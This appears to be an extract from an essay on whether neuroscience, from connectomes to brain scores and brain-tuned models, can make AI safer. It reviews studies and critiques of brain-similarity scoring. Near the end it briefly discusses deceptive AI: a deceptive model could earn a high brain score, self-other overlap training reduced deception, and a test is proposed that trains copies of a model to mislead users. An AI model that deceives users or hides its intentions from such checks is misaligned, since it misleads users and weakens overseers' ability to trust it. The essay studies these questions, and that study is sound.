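A second limit is that different circuits can behave alike. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied a small circuit in the lobster's stomach whose neurons fire in a repeating three-part rhythm. They modelled it with three neurons and seven synapses, using five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse. Running every combination meant simulating

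5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits

About 20% of them produced the three bursts in the right order. The researchers then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. A total of 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%, fell within the lobsters' range on all 15. In these circuits, most synapses could take any strength from zero to the maximum, but one had to be weak in nearly every circuit, as it is in real lobsters.

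Marder (2018), in an abstract for the *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, reports that real animals also vary, with many of the circuit's important settings differing two- to sixfold between individuals. Crabs with different settings all cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity, but their circuits fail in different ways under extreme conditions. AI systems that behave identically in every ordinary test could also fail in different ways under extreme conditions.

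In the models in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), the rhythm survived changes to the connections better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties. This is another difficulty for connectomes, because a wiring diagram doesn't show those properties.

If many settings work, an engineer who wants to copy a circuit's function doesn't have to match its details exactly. But she would need to know which features matter, such as the one synapse that has to be weak, and she can't learn that from a map of a single animal.

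### Goal, algorithm and hardware

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining a system that processes information. The first is its goal, or the problem it solves. The second is the algorithm, the steps it uses to solve that problem. The third is the hardware that carries out those steps, and a connectome describes part of that hardware.

A simple motion detector shows how loosely the levels constrain each other. Suppose two light sensors, A and B, connect to one cell, and A's signal takes 20 milliseconds longer to arrive than B's. A spot of light also takes 20 milliseconds to travel between the sensors. In one version, both sensors excite the cell, which fires only if their signals arrive together. In the other version, B excites the cell and A blocks it.

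| Direction of the spot | A's signal arrives | B's signal arrives | Fires if A excites | Fires if A blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A to B | 20 ms | 20 ms | Yes | No |
| From B to A | 40 ms | 0 ms | No | Yes |

The two versions have identical wiring but use different algorithms and detect opposite directions. Each algorithm can also run on many kinds of hardware. A slow synapse, a long fibre or an extra neuron could produce the delay, or the whole detector could be a few lines of code.

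Lappalainen and colleagues met this problem in their fly models, even though they knew which connections excite and which inhibit. Their 50 copies had the same wiring and the same task, but a cell type that detects upward motion in real flies preferred upward motion in some copies, downward motion in others, and had no preference in a third group. The average task errors for these groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group was best, but its error was less than half a per cent below that of the group with the direction reversed. Recording from that one cell type would show which group is correct, and also how two of the cells that feed it respond.

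Most of what a designer needs from the brain is at the upper two levels. To give an AI compassion, for example, she would need the rule that determines when another person's pleasure is rewarding, which she could then write in software. The wiring diagram would help her find that rule, but she would also need recordings and experiments to choose among the rules that fit the diagram.

### Whether brain maps would make AI safer

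In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) make a broad case for neuroscience as safety research. They argue that no single level of analysis is enough. Detailed simulation of the brain's hardware is probably many years away and would be very inefficient, but researchers who study only goals and algorithms might leave out a detail that makes people safe to live with. A sufficiently faithful simulation would include such details even if nobody had identified them. It would also produce a kind of mind that people have experience dealing with.

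Human-like minds aren't always safe. People wage war and favour their own group, and a brain simulation with small errors might behave in ways the original never would. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge these risks and therefore prefer to copy selected features, such as the capacity to cooperate.

Marblestone's proposal in Asterisk is closer to this selective approach. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. Prairie voles, for example, form lasting pairs, while the closely related meadow voles generally don't. Most of their wiring should be similar, so the differences would be a good place to look for the source of the bond. The lobster results suggest that one map per species wouldn't be enough, because some of the differences between two maps would come from variation among individuals. Marblestone also warns that even a perfect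 understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligent AI.

Maps are also limited as a way to study drives because the hypothalamus relies heavily on neuropeptides, signals that the worm's wiring diagram omitted and the fly model represented poorly. Wiring alone may therefore reveal less about the circuits most important to Byrnes's argument than about other circuits. Mappers could reduce this problem by also labelling the molecules that each neuron releases and detects.

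The main worry about brain mapping as safety research is that it could advance AI capabilities more than alignment. Mineault and colleagues prefer approaches that don't drastically increase capabilities, and they accept that some ways of studying and copying brains could add to the risk. If Byrnes is right that the cortex runs a powerful learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out, a map that helped researchers do so would bring brain-like AI closer. Developers could then build an AI that uses the algorithm before anyone knew what reward function to give it.

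How serious this is depends on which part of the brain researchers map. If the cortex repeats much the same circuit everywhere, a small piece could be enough to study its algorithm, and the MICrONS map of a cubic millimetre is already public. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised circuits that researchers would have to map individually. On this reasoning, extending the map to the whole brain would add more for alignment than for capabilities. But this depends on the cortex being uniform, and a whole-brain map would also show how the cortex connects to the rest of the brain, which may be part of what makes it work.

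Timing is the other difficulty. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers whether simulated human minds could arrive soon enough to do trusted thinking while superintelligence is being developed. Imaging a mouse brain would take about five years under Wellcome's plan, and a human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons. Faster tracing would help, but the AI that made it possible might be the AI people were hoping to align. Partial maps could be useful sooner. A project that began with the mouse hypothalamus could look for the rules behind a few social drives before the rest of the brain is mapped, but it would reveal less about how the cortex learns.

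## Using brain recordings to train AI models or to judge how brain-like they are

Developers can use brain data without a complete map of the brain. They can compare a model's internal activity with recordings from people or animals, or train the model to reproduce those recordings. Mineault and colleagues assess both ideas in their 2024 roadmap, which covers eight ways neuroscience could make AI safer.

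| Route | Assessment in the roadmap |
|---|---|
| Model the brain's sensory systems and copy their robustness | Feasible in mice and monkeys with current methods, more speculative in humans |
| Simulate a whole animal from recordings of its brain and behaviour | More practical than a cell-by-cell simulation, but mammal recordings cover few of the neurons |
| Simulate the brain cell by cell | Probably many years away |
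| Scale up models of human reasoning | Needs new test tasks, software and large sets of behavioural data |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Promising for speech, but no clear demonstration on a safety problem |
| Train AI in stages modelled on evolution | Depends on a training platform that nobody has built |
| Infer the brain's training objectives | Promising, but current data can't single out the right objective |
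| Use neuroscience methods to interpret AI | Already useful, though AI researchers may have adopted many of the insights |

Most of these routes need far more data than neuroscientists have. The number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles about every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every six to ten months. Mineault and colleagues also admit that the field lacks a theory of when and why imitating the brain should make a model safer.

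### How a brain score works

To score how brain-like a language model is, researchers give it the same sentences that people read or heard in a brain scanner. They record the model's activations and fit a linear map, a set of weights that predicts the brain's response from those activations. They then test the map on sentences they didn't use to fit it.

Suppose a tiny model has two units, A and B, and the best map for one point in the brain is 2 × A + 1 × B. The average response to the sentences used for fitting was 5. On four new sentences, the results are:

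| Sentence | A | B | Predicted response | Recorded response | Squared error | Squared error of always guessing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 9 |

The raw score is 1 − 6/20 = 0.70. Even a perfect model couldn't reach 1, because the same person's brain responds a little differently each time. Researchers estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, by measuring how closely repeated recordings, or recordings from different people, agree. If the ceiling is 0.875, the final score is 0.70 ÷ 0.875 = 0.80. Many groups instead use the correlation between predicted and recorded responses as the raw score, but the logic is the same.

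Real scores are much lower than in this example. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reports raw scores of 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, on a widely used set of scans. Dividing by the ceiling can make such a score look impressive. If noise limited a perfect model to 0.05, a raw score of 0.03 would become 60%.

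Researchers often call a high score "brain alignment", which is separate from alignment in the AI safety sense.

### What the scores seemed to show

Networks trained to recognise objects predict the activity of visual neurons better than older computer-vision programs. Language models also predict visual brain activity surprisingly well. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* compared people's brain responses to photographs with a language model's activations for written captions of the same photographs. Whole captions matched the brain data better than an average of their separate words, so the relations between the words mattered.

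In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues published the most influential study on language, which scored 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL did best, and on one dataset it reached the noise ceiling. Models that were better at predicting the next word also scored higher, which the researchers took as evidence that the brain works by predicting words. Even models with random weights did fairly well, which suggested that the transformer architecture was brain-like before any training.

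A later paper, *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, also examined timing. It used electrodes in people's brains and found that deeper layers of a language model corresponded to later activity in Broca's area as people processed each word.

But scores have not risen as AI has improved. Mineault and colleagues plotted results from Brain-Score, a public benchmark for vision models, and found almost no improvement on nine datasets over six years. They suggest that the models may be too similar to each other, or that the scores may be too noisy or may not distinguish well between models.

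### Good scores for the wrong reasons

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2022 that vision researchers were relying on the wrong evidence. Networks with high prediction scores fail to reproduce most of what psychologists have found in experiments on human vision. For example, when a picture combines the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, people usually see a cat, while many standard networks classify it as an elephant. Testing predictions on ordinary photographs can't reveal this difference, because the animal's outline and skin match in those photographs.

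*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* demonstrates the problem for a related score, which measures whether two systems represent the same pairs of images as similar. Suppose every animal in a set of photographs stands on grass and every vehicle on tarmac. A system that sorts by shape and one that sorts by background colour would both treat two animals as alike and an animal and a vehicle as different. They would get a high similarity score even though they classify the pictures by different features.

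For language, the most damaging criticism comes from *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the three datasets that Schrimpf's group used. The 2021 study had assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so a test sentence could come from the middle of a passage whose other sentences were in the fitting set. Recordings made close together tend to be similar whatever the person is reading. If the responses before and after a missing one are 3.0 and 3.2, then 3.1 is a good guess, even without any knowledge of language.

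Hadidi and colleagues built a model that encodes only which moments were close together within the same passage, sentence or story. With the random split, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better. It also accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-XL explained in the first dataset, more than 50% in the second and nearly all in the third. When the researchers held out whole passages, sentences or stories instead, this model's score fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's fell but stayed above zero.

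The fairer split overturned some of the earlier conclusions. GPT-style models, which process text only from left to right, no longer predicted brain activity consistently better than models that process it in both directions. In two of the three datasets, the layers that had scored best now tended to score worst. Models that take context into account still scored higher than fixed lists of word meanings on every dataset, as they had before.

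Feghhi and colleagues had already asked what remains of GPT2-XL's score once simpler features get the credit for what they can explain. They calculated

share explained by simple features = 1 − (score of both together − score of simple features) ÷ score of the language model

If the simple features score 0.030, the language model 0.032 and the two together 0.036, the language model adds 0.006 to the simple features' score. The simple features then account for 1 − 0.006/0.032, or about 81%, of the language model's score. The scans came from two experiments in which people read short passages.

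| Features, added one at a time | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Fixed meanings of the words | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Meanings of ambiguous words in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Only the first row shows a clear confound. Knowing what words mean is part of understanding language, so matching the brain on word meanings is a real similarity, though a much simpler system could do the same. The result for the untrained model, whose weights are random, weakens the original interpretation more. Sentence length and position explained 98.4% of its score in one experiment and all of it in the other, so these scans no longer support the claim that the architecture is brain-like.

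### The defenders' reply

Samuel Nastase, who studies how the brain processes spoken stories, reviewed the 2025 preprint of Hadidi's paper in *Open reviews* (Nastase, 2025). He agreed that the random splits were a mistake but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field because of it. In a spot-check, papers from several other laboratories had held out continuous stretches of data or entire stories. The three datasets in Hadidi's paper are also small and unusual. Two have five participants each, and in one the participants read 52 unconnected sentences. The link between how well models predict words and how well they predict brain activity has appeared in larger samples, including one with fMRI from 100 people. The published version of the critique acknowledges that many studies avoid these errors.

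However, a replicated link can still have another explanation. Mineault and colleagues cite a study by Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth in which a model trained to translate German into English predicted the brain activity of English speakers as well as a next-word predictor did. The speakers knew only English, so their brains were presumably not translating German. Both models may predict brain activity because their training produces useful information about language.

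Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, defends the scores against a different worry, that a model with thousands of units can fit almost anything. The correlations remained when Parra reduced the activations to fewer dimensions, and they were specific to models trained on human language. But they depended heavily on whether the models had information about word position, which fits the critics' account.

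Differences between the two sides of the brain may be harder to attribute to position. Most people rely mainly on the left hemisphere for language, yet early studies found that models predicted activity on both sides about equally well. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* reports that an asymmetry emerges as models become competent at grammar, and there is no obvious reason to expect sentence length to produce that asymmetry.

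### Stricter tests

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should count as brain-like only if it matches both behaviour and internal activity up to the noise ceiling. This standard would exclude a vision model that predicts neural activity well but mistakes cats for elephants.

Other tests compare the pattern of scores across brain regions. A model of one visual region should resemble the other regions to the same degree that the real region does. *Only Brains Align with Brains*, a 2026 paper, found that these patterns are very stable from person to person, but that even top-ranked vision models often fail to reproduce them. Models with nearly identical scores on the usual tests had very different patterns. The paper suggests that the usual scores may be good enough for choosing a tool to predict brain activity, but that a model of how the visual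 cortex works has to meet a higher standard.

Researchers can also test a scoring method on data generated by a known model, to see whether the method identifies that model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then generated artificial judgments from one model at a time and tested whether that model fitted those judgments best. Sometimes a different model fitted better, because a flexible linear map can reshape the wrong model until it fits.

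*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) sets the strictest test so far. To pass, a model has to predict brain activity better than scrambled and random controls, reproduce the pattern across brain regions, lose accuracy selectively when a relevant feature is removed, and come close to the agreement between brains. None of 146 combined results passed. But when Jia used one person's brain recording as the "model" for another's, it passed the region-pattern check on all nine measures in one dataset and on none in a second. A language model's failure on that check in the second dataset therefore shows little.

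Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, is less strict about how closely AI models must resemble the brain. Biologists learn from mice and flies even though these animals differ from humans, and neuroscientists could likewise experiment on AI models that are only partly brain-like. One way to make these models more useful is to train them on brain recordings.

### Training vision models on brain data

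A change to a photograph too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a chihuahua as a microwave. People mostly lack this weakness. If the visual system is robust against such changes, a network that imitates it might be too.

Several groups have trained classifiers partly on recordings from the visual cortex of mice or monkeys, or built them around a model of the visual cortex. In the results Mineault and colleagues collected, accuracy on noisy or manipulated images rose by 9.0% to 37.1%. But most of these studies compared their networks with ordinary ones, not with networks that already had good defences. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the network on manipulated images and needs no brain data.

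The roadmap includes simulations of the missing comparison. In them, an already robust artificial network stood in for the brain, and a second network learned to match the first network's internal activity.

| Training of the second network | Accuracy on manipulated inputs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45% |
| Matching the robust network's activity | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

These figures are for the smallest training set. Combining the two methods improved on adversarial training alone by at most one percentage point. That gain still matters, since developers might otherwise have to double their computing power to get it. However, in a second simulation the benefit shrank and then vanished as the researchers added noise to the activity, and real brain recordings are noisy. Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct path from brain data to robustness is "rather narrow".

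Human data that is cheaper to collect than brain recordings can also help. In one study, people clicked on the parts of an image that mattered for recognising it, and researchers trained networks to attend to the same parts. The networks became more resistant to some manipulated images and matched neurons in the visual cortex more closely, although their training used no brain recordings.

### Training speech and language models on brain data

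*Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) describes brain-tuning, a method for training speech models with brain recordings. The model processes a recording of a story, and an added layer uses the model's output to predict the fMRI response of someone who heard the same story. Training adjusts the added layer and most of the model to reduce the squared error of this prediction.

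*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports gains of up to 50% in brain scores, including on new datasets, after training on several people's scans at once. The method also needed only a fifth as much fMRI data. A 50% gain can be small in absolute terms, such as a rise from 0.10 to 0.15. The models also got better at tasks that depend on meaning, which is more interesting than the score because the training didn't aim at those tasks. Further training of any kind can change what a model does, so crediting the brain data with the improvement requires a comparison with equally long training on scans matched to the wrong stories or on more speech alone.

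The newest result, *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026), trained language models on fMRI responses to about a hundred stories. This improved the models' predictions of recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain. The two methods record such different signals that the models must have learned something about the brain's response to language, not just the quirks of a scanner. The improved predictions don't show whether the models behave any better.

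### Moral judgement in the scanner

Work on moral judgement has come closest to testing brain data on a safety problem. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on brain scans, on written moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark, or on both. The scans came from people who read short stories about harmful, offensive or neutral acts and rated how wrong each act was. The models trained on the questions alone served as the control.

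| Model | Accuracy after questions only | Accuracy after questions and scans | Brain score before training | Brain score after questions and scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% | 0.271 | 0.273 |

Training on the scans made no consistent difference to accuracy. Accuracy varied widely between runs, with some RoBERTa runs near 50% and others above 90%, so the small average gains in the first two rows mean little. Training on the scans didn't reliably raise the brain scores either. The models also predicted activity in regions involved in moral reasoning no better than in visual regions, which served as a control.

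This is weak evidence against the idea in general, because the models were small and already old in 2024 and the scans were few. Mineault and colleagues think a serious attempt would need tens or preferably hundreds of hours of recordings from each person. They mention a project that scanned people watching six seasons of *Friends*, about 50 hours of television. A larger dataset would help with noise, but would not by itself separate moral judgement from everything else the brain does as someone reads a disturbing story.

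A developer should also ask what brain scans add to people's answers. Speech conveys about 39 bits of information a second, and by one estimate many other kinds of behaviour are limited to about 10. The best rates that Mineault and colleagues found for decoding language from the brain were about 13 bits a second with implanted electrodes and 7 with fMRI. Asking people is therefore usually cheaper and more informative than scanning them. Mineault and colleagues see a better case for brain data where people can't or won't report what is going on in their minds, for instance when they are hiding an intention. But reading a hidden intention from a scan would be another reverse inference. Self-other overlap training needed no brain recordings, and it reduced deception in its tests by far more than the scans changed any of the results described here.

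### From representations to motives

With good controls, a high brain score shows that a model's activations contain some of the information that a part of the brain also tracks, in a form that a linear map can extract. The tests have to use continuous stretches of held-out data, preferably from new people, and control for simple features such as word position. Even then, the brain and the model may use the information in different ways.

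A high brain score may reveal little about a model's motives. A con artist and an honest adviser can understand the same sentence equally well, and their language areas may respond to it in much the same way. If a helpful model and a deceptive one are about equally likely to get a high score, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the score is no reason to trust either of them. Byrnes's theory leads to the same conclusion, because an AI could have very human-like concepts with any reward function, and the language and vision scores come mostly from the cortex, not the steering subsystem.

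Mineault and colleagues hope to infer the brain's objectives more directly, but scores that can't distinguish predicting English from translating German are unlikely to identify something as subtle as a concern for fairness. They also suggest working backwards from dopamine. If dopamine carries the temporal-difference error, then rearranging the formula gives

reward = error + current value − γ × next value

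Inferring an animal's rewards from its dopamine signals requires knowing the values it expects as well as the prediction error. Suppose its dopamine neurons don't react when juice arrives, so the error is zero, and it expects nothing afterwards. If it fully expected juice worth 1, the reward was 0 (the error) + 1 (the value expected before) − 0 (the value expected after) = 1. If it expected nothing and doesn't care for juice, the reward was 0. The recording is the same in both cases, so the experimenter has to observe the animal's choices to tell them apart. Mineault and colleagues therefore recommend combining brain data with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, but they note that existing methods work only in simple settings and rest on doubtful assumptions about how rational the animal is.

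Researchers could test whether any brain score reveals anything about an AI's goals. They could train copies of one model towards opposite goals, such as informing users and misleading them, and score every copy on the same recordings. If the scores didn't differ between copies with opposite goals, a developer could learn nothing about a new model's goals from its brain score.
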